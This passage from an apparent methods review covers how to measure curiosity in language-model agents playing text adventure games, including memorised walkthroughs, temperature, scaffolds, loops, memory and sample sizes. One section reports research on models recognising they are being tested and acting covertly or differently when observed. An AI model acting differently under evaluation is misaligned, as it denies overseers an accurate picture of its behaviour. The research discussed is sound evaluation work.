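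Models from 2025 still seem to have remembered only part of what they needed. In *TextQuests*, GPT-5 made 37.8% of the possible progress unaided and 70.0% with the games' official hint booklets. The hints would have added little if it had remembered the solutions and been able to use them. In Gerrits's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 entered the maze in *Zork I* and noted that the maze "has a specific solution", but then planned to drop objects to mark its path or try directions systematically. It seems to have remembered that a solution existed, but not what it was. It never scored more than about 75 of the 350 points.

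By late 2026, remembered walkthroughs mattered much more. Cui and colleagues think that GPT-6 Astra, which recognised *Zork I* at once, differs from earlier models mainly in its ability to persist. Earlier models would start a remembered sequence but fall into loops after the first death or unexpected event, whereas Astra recovers and follows the sequence to its end. However, in 29 of Jericho's 54 games, none of Astra's five runs reached the maximum score within 500 steps, so either its memory or its execution remains patchy.

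A researcher can check the log for signs that the model is reciting a remembered walkthrough. The best signs are actions that the model had no way to infer from the game's text, such as walking straight through a maze or saying a magic word before finding it. Opening the mailbox in *Zork* isn't good evidence, because almost any new player would do that.

#### New games and altered ones

The most reliable control is a game that the model can't have seen. Cui and colleagues call for newly written games that stay out of circulation, and Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* suggests using one that nobody has published online. Generated games are easier to produce, and Zhang and colleagues already screen theirs for familiarity. A model can't follow a remembered route through a new game, but it can still rely on habits learned from the genre.

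Researchers can alter a famous game to test how an agent uses its memory of it. Renaming the rooms and objects makes the game harder to recognise but leaves the old route usable. If the map is rewired instead, the agent may still recognise the game, but the route no longer works. Suppose a walkthrough goes east, down and north, and the researcher moves the last exit to the west. An agent that types "north" when the description mentions only a western exit is probably reciting the walkthrough. If the agent inspects more in the rewired game than in the original, its memory may have reduced its exploration of the original, although it may also be trying to work out what has changed.

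#### A quiz before play

A researcher can also ask the model about the game beforehand, in a separate session so that the questions don't influence its play. *FlashAdventure* (2025) describes such a quiz for graphical adventure games. GPT-4o showed signs of contamination or hallucination on 3 of 10 questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of contamination and still played better. In one case, GPT-4o revealed knowledge of a game but failed to carry out the corresponding action when it played. Researchers can therefore use the altered maps to test whether a model acts on the knowledge that the quiz suggests it has.

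Some correct answers will be guesses. A model asked what lies under a rug may say "a trapdoor" because adventure games commonly have one there. Researchers can estimate how often the model guesses correctly by asking similar questions about an invented game. Only the part of the score above that rate suggests memory.

### Suspecting a test

A model may also explore more because it has guessed that someone is studying its curiosity. Models can often recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Berglund and colleagues (2025) in which leading models were asked to distinguish records of tests from records of real use and did so well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an internal distinction between the two in at least some layers of every model it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator that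 declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

The effect on behaviour is less clear. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that models' remarks about being tested made little difference to what they did, and Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that adding or removing such remarks in models' reasoning changed how often the models acted covertly, and other evidence that altering test awareness inside a model can shift its behaviour in either direction. This research mostly concerns safety, so it doesn't show whether an agent that suspects a test would read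 more diaries or fewer.

Checking an agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test will miss models that don't write their suspicion down, and it can also flag models that suspect nothing. The seven-point scale in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts remarks about being in a simulated environment as test awareness, but a text game is a simulated environment, so an agent can say so without suspecting a test. A stricter rule for games would count only remarks about being watched or assessed, such as "they want to see whether I open this".

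Bose's named and unnamed prompts suggest a more direct way to check whether guessing the study's purpose changes the agent's behaviour. In some runs the researcher tells the agent that the study is about curiosity, in others that it is about memory for maps, and in the rest the researcher doesn't mention a purpose. If the agent reads the weather log equally often in all three conditions, guessing the purpose probably wouldn't have changed its behaviour. If it reads the log more often only when told the study is about curiosity, guessing the purpose could have an effect, although the agent may also have treated the word "curiosity" as an instruction. Bose proposes testing incorrect labels in the same way but hasn't yet done so.

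### Is a trained habit still a disposition?

One could object that these controls set too high a standard. People's curiosity also comes from evolution, parents and school, and we don't call a child incurious because a teacher encouraged her to ask questions. If a model is inclined to look inside things because it was trained on adventure games, it still has that inclination. Szeider similarly thinks the behaviour patterns of agents without tasks probably reflect training data, but argues that stable patterns still help to predict what agents will do when they have no instructions left to follow.

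The objection is right about training. The behavioural definition of curiosity excludes behaviour that the task or the instructions call for, but it doesn't depend on how a disposition arose. Prompts are less clear. A system prompt that includes "you are curious" is an instruction to the model. But if a company puts it in every copy of a product, the prompt is part of the scaffold, and it seems reasonable to call the resulting agent curious without making any claim about the underlying model.

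The controls are still useful, because most of them ask how far a disposition extends rather than whether it is genuine:

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Graded prompts | How much does the agent explore without being asked? |
| Permission to stop | Does it continue only because it thinks it has to? |
| The same world as an archive | Does it look around outside adventure games? |
| An incurious narrator | Does its behaviour depend on the role it is playing? |
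| New, renamed or rewired games | Does it explore when it can't rely on a known route? |
| A quiz before play | What could it already have known? |
| Naming the study, correctly or not | Would guessing the purpose change what it does? |

An agent that reads optional texts only in adventure games has a narrow disposition, and whether to call it curiosity depends on what leads the agent to read them. The dials on the workbench can help show this. If the agent reliably prefers an unsolved dial to a solved one when nothing in the prompt favours either, it is choosing the dial for the information, even if it learned to do so from transcripts of other people's games.

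## Skill, memory and random sampling

An agent's exploration rate can change even when its inclinations stay the same. A curious agent that gets stuck, or can't find wording the game accepts, will have a low rate, which is a false negative. False positives may occur when a forgetful agent gets a high rate by returning to rooms it has already seen. Researchers therefore need to know how much of a rate comes from skill, memory and settings.

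### What temperature does to a command

A language model writes a command in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible token a score, z, and a sampling program turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the token with the highest score. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a 90% chance at a temperature of 1, it has a 99% chance at 0.5 and a 75% chance at 2.

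People often describe a higher temperature as more exploration. Gurjar and colleagues object that temperature varies the tokens, while a game responds to whole commands. Suppose an agent standing at a desk chooses among four commands. Treating each command as a single choice for simplicity, the probabilities might be:

| Command | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| examine desk | 60% | 43% |
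| look at desk | 25% | 28% |
| x desk | 10% | 17% |
| open drawer | 5% | 12% |

The first three commands do the same thing. At the higher temperature the wording varies much more, but the agent still examines the desk 88% of the time.

Higher temperatures also cause mistakes, which add up over a command. If each of five tokens has a 10% chance of going wrong, 41% of commands will contain an error. Gurjar and colleagues measured the effect on scores in TextWorld's cooking games, as percentages of the maximum:

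| Model | T = 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 34.1 | 30.7 | 14.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.7 | 23.7 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 21.8 | 12.8 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 60.2 | 54.6 | 39.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 |

They attribute the decline to invalid and incoherent commands. Because such commands are varied, the number of distinct commands could well have risen as the scores fell.

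Raising the temperature works better when every option is valid and only one word long. In another of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B chose among five coloured buttons 500 times. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others 40%. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7, in 90% of runs the model never pressed the best button in the second half. At 1.5, it pressed that button at least once in the second half of every run.

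The effect of temperature also depends on which part of the agent it applies to. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) describes an agent that uses one language model to predict how the world works and then acts on that prediction. Raising that model's temperature strongly affected how well the agent explored. By contrast, temperature made almost no difference to how often Engländer and colleagues' agent opened the planted solution. Pan and colleagues found that most of the new combinations models tried at higher temperatures in *Little Alchemy 2* produced nothing.

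Many current models restrict the temperature setting, so researchers can't always control for it by running every model at the same value. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. According to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only with its reasoning switched off. A researcher can instead run each model at its default temperature, report that, and repeat the test at several temperatures where possible. If changing the temperature shifts one model's rate by as much as the gap between two models, that gap is weak evidence that the models differ in curiosity.

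### More exploration from the same model

Gurjar and colleagues' method, DORA Explorer, makes an agent explore more without retraining its model. At each turn, the model decides whether to act as usual or to explore, and it is instructed to explore only if it is stuck in a loop or unsure what to do next. If it chooses to explore, it lists 20 possible commands at once, and the program discards any that the agent has already tried after the same reply from the game.

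The program then ranks the remaining commands by the probability the model assigns to them. It ranks a command higher if its average probability per token is high, and lower if a few tokens are much less likely than the rest, since such commands are often malformed. Finally, it picks a command at random, weighted towards the top of the ranking. The model sets the strength of the weighting.

With DORA, Llama 3.1 8B saw more than twice as many unique observations in TextWorld and ScienceWorld as it did with ordinary prompts. It also got stuck less. Gurjar and colleagues count a loop whenever the agent repeats a command after the same reply, and a recovery if it then reaches a new state within three steps:

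| Environment | Loops, plain prompt | Loops, DORA | Recovery, plain prompt | Recovery, DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 612 | 185 | 0.5% | 19.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 2,551 | 1,234 | 0.35% | 3.6% |
| ALFWorld | 811 | 111 | 0% | 10.8% |

Telling the agent to try more exploratory commands when stuck didn't help in TextWorld, where it looped 663 times. With DORA, the model chose to explore on only 4% of its steps there, so occasional exploration seems to be enough to break a loop that would otherwise use up much of the run. Some of the improvement comes directly from the program, which removes commands that would repeat a loop.

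In a control experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, the agent kept the lists of candidates but picked from them at random. It scored 15.3% in TextWorld, compared with 45.4% for full DORA and 29.2% for the plain prompt. It chose to explore slightly more often than full DORA did (49.9% of steps against 42.4%), so exploring more often didn't lead to better play. Gurjar and colleagues don't report how many unique observations this agent made, so we can't tell whether it also saw fewer places.

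DORA, a program outside the model, doubled one of the standard counts of exploration for Llama. It did not change the model's weights, and its ranking favours plausible commands rather than informative ones, so it would be odd to conclude that it made Llama curious. Two models' exploration rates are therefore comparable only if the models run in the same scaffold.

### Loops and invalid commands

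The loops in these experiments are a common source of false negatives. Dupty and colleagues studied them by training two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same ALFWorld games. One copy lost a little reward, a fortieth of the reward for success, whenever the game gave a reply that had already appeared in that run. After 100 training steps, they tested both copies on 128 runs in familiar scenes:

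| Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that repeated an earlier one | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Moves to a location already visited | 68.6% | 41.3% |
| Information-gathering actions that revealed something new | 43.5% | 67.4% |
| Distinct locations visited per run | 4.68 | 6.17 |
| Commands the game could carry out | 68.0% | 82.4% |
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% |

The differences were about as large in unfamiliar scenes, although Dupty and colleagues trained each version only once.

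In one game, both agents had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. The agent trained without the penalty picked up the mug, then kept trying to go to the place where it already was. The game returned "Nothing happens." on 31 of that agent's 50 steps. The other agent finished in eight steps. The stuck agent's log shows very little exploration, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what the agent would have explored if it had not got stuck.

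With fewer failed commands, an agent would visit more locations even if it chose its destinations in the same way. The agent without the penalty issued 33.8 commands per run, of which about 23 worked, and it visited 0.20 locations per working command. The penalised agent issued about 25 working commands. At the same rate it would have visited 5.1 locations, but it visited 6.17. This rough calculation suggests that fewer errors explain about a quarter of the increase, and that the rest comes from going to new places more often. That isn't clear evidence of curiosity, though, because the task was usually to find an object, and an unvisited cupboard is a sensible place to look.

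Failed runs can also differ greatly in ways that a success rate doesn't show. Dupty and colleagues compared a fully trained version of their agent with one trained by an existing method called GiGPO. In failed runs, 72% of the GiGPO agent's replies were repeats, compared with 27% for their agent, which mostly kept finding new things until it ran out of steps.

The size of the overall difference between these two methods depends on the measure used. The paper's repetitive action rate, which counts repeated commands as well as repeated replies, was 45.3% for GiGPO and 11.5% for the paper's own method. Another comparison in the paper, which used much shorter runs and counted only repeated replies, gave 16.7% and 8.7%.

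Listing the valid commands in the prompt is the usual way to prevent invalid ones, but it doesn't always work. Dupty and colleagues' prompt listed every command the game would accept at that moment, and the agent without the penalty still issued invalid ones about a third of the time. A list can also cue the agent to read an optional diary.

A list of general command forms, such as "examine (object)", gives the agent fewer hints. The scaffold can also accept near misses, so that "look below tarpaulin" works as well as "look under tarpaulin". Failed commands that name an optional object should be counted separately, because an agent that tries three wordings for looking under the tarpaulin has shown more interest than one that ignores it, even if none of them works and it discovers nothing.

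### Rooms the agent has forgotten

Some of the revisits in Dupty and colleagues' experiment may have been due to forgetting, because the prompt included only the agent's most recent steps. Suppose a scaffold keeps the last ten turns, and an agent reads a letter on turn 5 and again on turn 30. By turn 30, the first reading is no longer in the model's input, so the letter is new to it. In the log, the agent moves around a lot and inspects things often, which is easy to mistake for curiosity.

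A researcher can check whether forgetting explains an agent's repeated actions by recording, for each one, whether the game's earlier reply was still in the model's input. Forgetting is probably the cause if the reply had dropped out, but a repeat needs another explanation if the reply was still there.

One possible explanation is that the model doesn't use its history well. The models in *TextQuests* kept their entire history, which could exceed 100,000 tokens, but as it grew they often believed they had picked up items that they hadn't, or wandered in circles. In *Wishbringer*, most of them had trouble getting back down a cliff they had climbed, although they only had to reverse their earlier directions. In *Zork I*, Gerrits saw ChatGPT return several times to a mailbox it had already emptied and try to open it. If curiosity were measured by counting interactions, this would look like a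 lasting interest in the mailbox.

Better memory can change how an agent explores even when the model stays the same. *Memorilla* (2026) describes a trained memory added to a model whose weights are frozen. In TextWorld, Qwen3-4B with its plain history used up its token allowance in 71% of runs, sometimes by cycling between rooms it had already explored. With the trained memory, this fell to 58%. An untrained version of the memory led to fewer completed games than the plain history.

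The scaffold can reduce the effect of forgetting by supplying a map, which may help some models much more than others. *VisEscape* (2025), a benchmark of virtual escape rooms, tested two models with and without a record of which scenes and objects they had explored. Over the first 100 steps, LLaVA-v1.6-34B saw far fewer of the scenes needed to escape when it had no record, while InternVL2.5-38B saw only slightly fewer. Comparing models without a map may therefore partly rank them by memory.

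The record in *VisEscape* also listed what the agent had not yet explored. In a study of curiosity, the agent could treat such a list as instructions, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did with the remark about 80 letters. The map should show the rooms the agent has visited and how they connect, without listing or counting what remains. Running the test with and without the map would show how much of the rate depends on memory.

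### Reasoning effort and tools

How much a model reasons before acting can also make it look more or less curious. In Engländer and colleagues' experiments, more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b much more likely to open a solution it had found on Terminal-Bench, while a file-editing tool made agents less likely to do so. Keeping or discarding earlier reasoning had a small effect too. The agent interacted with the solution in 40.4% of runs when the scaffold discarded its earlier reasoning and in 35.8% when the scaffold kept that reasoning.

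More reasoning doesn't always help. In *TextQuests*, models that used more tokens generally made more progress, but only up to a point. Gerrits found that extended thinking made no difference to scores in *Zork I*.

Default settings are a poor basis for comparison because they differ between models and change between versions. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before answering, at medium effort unless the user chooses another level, whereas users could turn reasoning off in Claude Opus 5. Researchers should fix the effort level and the tools, and report both. One company's "medium" may not match another's, so it helps to test more than one level and report how many tokens each model used per step.

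### A test that requires exploring

Even with these settings fixed, an agent may lack the skill to explore. Researchers can test this by giving it a task that it can complete only by exploring.

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could move around a five-by-five grid to reach a goal. When the models knew where the goal was, they reached it efficiently. When the goal was hidden and they saw only their own position, they did much worse and often returned to squares they had already visited. A prompt telling them to use their record of visited squares helped but didn't solve the problem. The models were older ones, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 at the latest, but the comparison is still useful. An agent that fails only when the goal is hidden can move around but can't search well, so if it explores little by choice, that is weak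 evidence that it lacks curiosity.

For an optional diary, the equivalent is a second version of the game in which the diary contains a code the agent needs. An agent that finds and reads the diary only when it needs the code can read the optional diary but chooses not to. If the agent fails to find and read the diary in both versions, its failure to read the optional one is not evidence about its curiosity.

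Some published experiments can serve as rough checks of this kind. Engländer and colleagues' agent nearly always opened the solution file when told to, so inability doesn't explain why it usually left the file alone otherwise. Ye and colleagues' exploration test could provide a similar check for text games. If an agent covers most of a house when asked to explore, but ignores the cupboards in a similar house when nobody has asked, lack of skill probably isn't the reason. If it covers little even when asked, it is much harder to tell why it ignores the cupboards.

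An agent can be competent in general and still get stuck in a particular run. The errand itself can test for this. Suppose the address for a parcel is on a label inside a closed cupboard, so the agent has to search, open things and find its way back before it can deliver the parcel. The optional diary becomes available only after that. A run passes if the agent delivers the parcel, and the researcher calculates the reading rate from the runs that pass. Two invented agents show why this matters:

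| Invented agent | Runs that passed | Read the diary, all runs | Read the diary, passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 of 40 | 12 of 40 (30%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |
| B | 10 of 40 | 6 of 40 (15%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Agent A seems twice as curious as agent B across all runs, but among the runs that passed, agent B read the diary nearly twice as often. Ten runs are too few to tell which agent is more curious. The 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 83% for agent B and about 19% to 47% for agent A.

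Selecting runs this way can also introduce a bias. An agent is more likely to find the label in runs where it happens to look inside everything, and it may also be more likely to read the diary in those runs. Agent B's 60% could therefore overstate how often it would read the diary if it always got that far. Starting some extra runs just after the delivery, with the same history for both agents, would avoid this bias because every run would then reach the diary.

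## Combining the measures in one experiment

Any one of these tests can give a misleading result. A high reading rate may come from a habit, for example, and a visit to an unfamiliar room may come from the order of the exits. These errors have different causes, so several tests are unlikely to be wrong about the same agent in the same direction. Agreement between tests is therefore better evidence of curiosity than a high score on any one of them.

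### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers can check this by repeating the same game, moving the agent to a new game of the same kind, or rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. Suppose an agent reads 70% of the optional letters in one batch of runs, 68% in a second batch in the same house, and 35% in a different house. The rate is repeatable in the first house but does not generalize to the other.

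A measure can be reliable and have nothing to do with curiosity. The average length of an agent's commands, for example, is probably very repeatable. A measure must also be valid, meaning that it reflects what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists look for two kinds of evidence of validity. One is convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same thing. An agent that reads useless letters should also tend to examine backward clocks and prefer unsolved dials.

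A measure has discriminant validity if it does not simply track something else. Simon Says, the game with nothing to discover, could help check this. If the models that read the most letters are also the ones that score best on Simon Says, the letter test probably measures how well a model follows a long record.

Two tests of the same thing can seem to disagree because they are unreliable:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

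Reliability ranges from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect repeatability. If the true correlation is 0.6 and both tests have a reliability of 0.5, researchers should expect an observed correlation of only 0.3.

A correlation that small would be hard to detect because there are few models to test, and several versions of one company's model hardly count as separate agents. With 12 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

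Tagliabue and Dung looked for agreement between the topics that models said they liked and the letters the models read. They argue that if several independent measures agree across many conditions, the most plausible explanation is that they all measure the same thing. They regard disagreement as harder to interpret, because the measures may not suit language models. This reasoning requires the measures to be independent. A prompt that describes the agent as curious could raise both its questionnaire score and its reading rate, and the agreement would then show nothing about what the agent does without that description.

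### Three measures of curiosity in people

Measures of curiosity don't always agree in people either. In *Level Design Patterns That Invoke Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Gómez-Maureira, Kniestedt and colleagues (2021) had 254 people play *Shinobi Valley*, a three-dimensional game built for the study. The player controls a ninja monkey in a valley, where a path leads to the monkey's master. For most players, the valley also had twelve places to explore away from the path, including mountains, caves, stacks of stones and a patch of fog, none of which held a reward. When players reached the master, they learned that he was meditating and that they should come back later, which gave them up to five minutes of free time.

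The researchers measured curiosity in three ways. The game recorded each player's position five times a second, which showed how far players strayed from the path and how widely they roamed. At set times, players answered a pop-up question about how curious they felt at that moment. After the game, they filled in the Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale, a questionnaire about how curious they generally are. Nobody had told them the study was about curiosity.

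The three measures hardly agreed. Questionnaire scores were unrelated to the curiosity ratings during play and to what the players did, except that people who scored high on thrill-seeking varied the direction of the camera more. The ratings during play were also unrelated to how much players explored the twelve places. The statistical method compared the evidence for a correlation with the evidence for none, so these results are some evidence that the measures are unrelated.

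Gómez-Maureira and colleagues suggest that it may take very little curiosity to explore a game like this, or that people's curiosity in daily life may not carry over into games. They also note that the pop-up appeared at fixed times rather than when a player reached something interesting. Another possible reason is that the behavioural measures were not very reliable, since each person played once and took less than four minutes on average to reach the master.

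The players' circumstances made much more difference. Players explored much less along the path when they were told that their master was waiting at the end of it. Once they had reached him and had to wait, they generally explored more than players who had started without a goal. An agent with a delivery to make may behave similarly, so its behaviour before the delivery could be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

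However, waiting may also make players leave the path out of boredom rather than curiosity. Players most often described their feelings as "curious" before the wait and "bored" during it. When the researchers asked players why they had left the path, 56% mentioned exploring, 31% having to wait and 13% boredom.

Players who were sure of being paid also explored less, mainly during the wait. But payment depended on where the researchers had recruited them, so the difference may come from the kind of person who takes part in paid online studies.

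### Giving questionnaires to models

The revised curiosity questionnaire has 24 items, four for each of six facets such as joyous exploration and social curiosity. *Five-dimensional curiosity-scale (5DCR)*, a page from the German social-science institute GESIS, reports good evidence of its reliability and validity from samples of several hundred people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In *Why Did Apple Fall To The Ground*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started from this questionnaire to build a framework for evaluating language models on dimensions such as information seeking, thrill seeking and social curiosity.

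A questionnaire that works in people may not work in models. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general personality questionnaires do, giving each item to each model 27 times with different prompts and temperatures. The questionnaires were fairly reliable for instruction-tuned models, which gave much more stable answers than models without that training.

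Han and colleagues then tested whether the answers of 12 such models predicted their behaviour in tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance.

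This test may be slightly harsh. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately to test whether its behaviour shifted when its answers did. If a model's answers hardly vary, they can't predict much of the variation in its behaviour. Comparing different models, as psychologists compare different people, might give a different result. But another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy.

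Superficial changes to a prompt can also change a model's answers. Tagliabue and Dung gave four models a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, asking each item in a separate conversation. Some versions of the prompt told the model to put its answer in a code block or to add a flower emoji after every word. Such additions generally changed the scores, even though they didn't change the meaning of the questions.

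Tagliabue and Dung found that most of the other commercial models they tried refused to answer, in some cases every time. They attribute this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional or introspective terms. A model with that training might also deny being curious, whatever it does in a game.

### Counting a model's questions

The questions a model asks are closer to behaviour than its descriptions of itself are, but in many studies the researchers tell the model to ask them. Javaji and Zhu, in *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a2+b2=c2?*, prompted models to ask the questions a curious person might ask on first seeing each of 1,988 scientific statements. This tests whether a model can ask such questions rather than whether it is inclined to.

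In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) told models to write questions as someone from one of 18 countries would, and compared these questions with ones that people in those countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. They also had the models rank 16 topics by how curious people in each country would be about them.

The models' question style most closely resembled that of people from Western countries, but their topic rankings showed no regional pattern. For five of the six models, the rankings were slightly negatively correlated with people's interests. Question style and topic choice may be separate things, in which case it isn't clear that both measure curiosity.

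Borah, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *CURIOUSTOGETHER*, had groups of agents work on problems together and made some of them "curious" by telling them to ask questions. The researchers treat curiosity as a prompting technique rather than a trait. They also ran a control that would be useful in games. Both groups received the same instructions, except that one had to ask a question about missing information or an overlooked assumption, and the other had to review the same reasoning without asking anything. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the questions rather than extra advice in the prompt.

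In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) instead classified the assistant's questions in four public collections of ordinary conversations, one of which contains replies written by people in the role of the assistant. Only 17% to 28% of the questions counted as curiosity-oriented, such as "What problem does it solve?" Many of the others asked for details needed for the task or kept the conversation going, such as "Would you like me to continue?"

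GPT-5 mini classified the questions, and agreed with human annotators 92% of the time on whether a question was curiosity-oriented. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82 out of a maximum of 1, so the classification seems fairly reliable.

The rate of curiosity-oriented questions is less clearly a valid measure of curiosity in the behavioural sense. The category includes questions such as "What assumptions are you making?", which a tutor might ask for the student's benefit, whereas a curious agent asks to learn the answer. The rate was also higher in conversations about research and reasoning than in fully specified tasks. In a separate survey, most people preferred getting a direct answer to being asked either kind of question. Companies that train models on people's preferences may therefore be discouraging questions, without necessarily changing how the models behave in a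 game.

No study seems to have tested whether a model's questions, or its answers to a curiosity questionnaire, predict how much it explores in a game. Tagliabue and Dung came closest with their rooms of letters, but they measured which topics models liked, not how curious the models were. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) reports that text-game agents explored more regions and scored higher when researchers gave them high openness, a personality trait related to curiosity. This shows that an assigned personality can affect exploration, but not that a model's own answers predict it.

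The missing study would be fairly simple. Researchers could give many models the questionnaire in one session and the game in another, so that the questionnaire wouldn't reveal the purpose of the game. They would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

### An illustrative experiment

This hypothetical experiment shows how several of the earlier tests could work together. An agent carries a parcel up ten floors to an attic. On each floor, it has to read a notice with directions to the next staircase. When it delivers the parcel, the game displays a message that the errand is complete and the score is final.

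On the way down, each floor has two notices, the one the agent has already read and one it hasn't. The unread notice is about something useless, such as last year's rainfall. The door to the stairs opens once the agent has read either notice, so neither choice saves time. Each run therefore gives ten choices between a new notice and a familiar one. An agent with no preference should choose the unread notice about half the time if the researcher balances the order, names and contents of the notices.

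The experiment has five conditions:

- Neutral prompt: the prompt describes the errand and explains how to enter commands, without mentioning exploration. The other conditions use the same prompt.
- Information at a cost: the score stays open on the way down and equals the number of coins the agent has left. On half the floors the unread notice costs a coin, and on the other half the familiar one does. The other notice is free.
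- Noise or learnable object: after the delivery, the agent finds the random dial and the learnable one in the attic.
- Reskinned world: the house becomes an office archive with the same layout, and the notices become logs.
- Full map: on the way down, the scaffold shows the agent which rooms it has visited and which notices it has read.

The table shows what six explanations predict. Percentages are the share of choices for the unread notice.

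| Explanation | Neutral prompt | Information at a cost | Noise or learnable object | Reskinned world | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 50% | Pays half the time for either notice | Turns both equally | 50% | 50% |
| Obedience | 50% | Doesn't pay | No preference | 50% | 50% |
| Genre habit | Above 50% | May pay for unread notices | Turns both, whatever it learns | 50% | Above 50% |
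| Score-seeking | 50% | Doesn't pay | Leaves both alone | 50% | 50% |
| Forgetfulness | Near 50% | Doesn't pay, because both look new | Returns to a dial it has solved | Near 50% | Above 50% |
| Behavioural curiosity | Above 50% | Sometimes pays for unread notices only | Prefers the learnable dial until it is solved | Above 50% | Above 50% |

Suppose an agent chooses the unread notice 68% of the time in the house and sometimes pays a coin for it. Either curiosity or genre habit could explain this. If the agent then divides its turns equally between the dials and chooses the unread log only 51% of the time in the archive, habit is the better explanation.

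Obedience and score-seeking have almost identical rows in the table. To separate them, the researcher can repeat the neutral condition with one change at a time. An obedient agent should read more of the new notices when the prompt tells it to explore, while a score-seeker should read more when the score can still change and a notice might contain something useful. A score-seeker that doesn't believe the announcement that the score is final would also go above 50% in the neutral condition, so the researcher should question copies of the agent about the announcement.

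Unlike the other explanations, which make an agent appear to have a preference, forgetfulness hides one here. An agent that likes unread notices but has lost its record of the first ten can't tell which notice is new. If the map raises its rate of choosing the new notice from 50% to 65%, the low rate came from poor memory.

An agent may also have both curiosity and adventure-game habits, in which case its rate might fall from 75% in the house to 60% in the archive. The archive rate would then be the better estimate of its curiosity, although office habits may have lowered it.

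### How many runs are enough

Suppose the researcher wants to detect an agent that chooses the unread notice 60% of the time, when an agent with no preference would choose it 50% of the time. The usual standard is a 5% risk of finding a preference that isn't there and an 80% chance, called the power, of finding one that is. The number of independent choices needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

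The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. With ten choices per run, 20 runs would seem to be enough.

Treating choices in the same run as independent would be a mistake. By the fifth floor, the agent's input includes its choices from the first four, and a language model often continues a pattern it finds in its input. If the agent misunderstood the announcement in the attic, the error may affect all ten choices. An agent that finds the first few rainfall reports dull may also stop reading new notices, even if it was curious at the start.

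The intra-run correlation measures how alike the choices in a run are. When an agent has no overall preference, a correlation of 0.2 means that two choices from the same run match 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they were independent. The design effect shows how many times more choices the researcher needs as a result:

design effect = 1 + (choices per run − 1) × intra-run correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

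The experiment therefore needs 194 × 2.8 ≈ 543 choices, or 55 runs. A researcher who stopped at 20 runs and treated all the choices as independent would find a preference in about 24% of agents that had none, instead of 5%.

Adding choices to each run doesn't help much:

| Choices per run | Design effect | Runs needed | Total choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 70 | 350 |
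| 10 | 2.8 | 55 | 550 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 47 | 940 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 42 | 2,100 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the experiment needs at least 39 runs, however many choices each run contains. The correlation is a guess until the researcher has done some trial runs. If it turned out to be 0.5, the experiment would need 107 runs of ten choices. If the agent always made the same choice throughout a run, each run would count as a single choice and the experiment would need 194 runs.

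These figures are for comparing one condition with 50%. Comparing two conditions takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. To detect a fall from 60% in the house to 50% in the archive, the researcher would need about 109 runs in each world. With fewer, the researcher could easily find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that the agent behaves the same in both.

Runs in the same house may also resemble each other, so the researcher should use several houses if the conclusion is meant to cover more than one. Han and colleagues had a similar problem with repeated answers from the same model. Their statistical model allowed for differences between prompts and temperatures, and they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole traits or tasks rather than single answers. For the notices, the equivalent is to resample whole runs, or whole houses if there are enough.

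### Why predictions should come first

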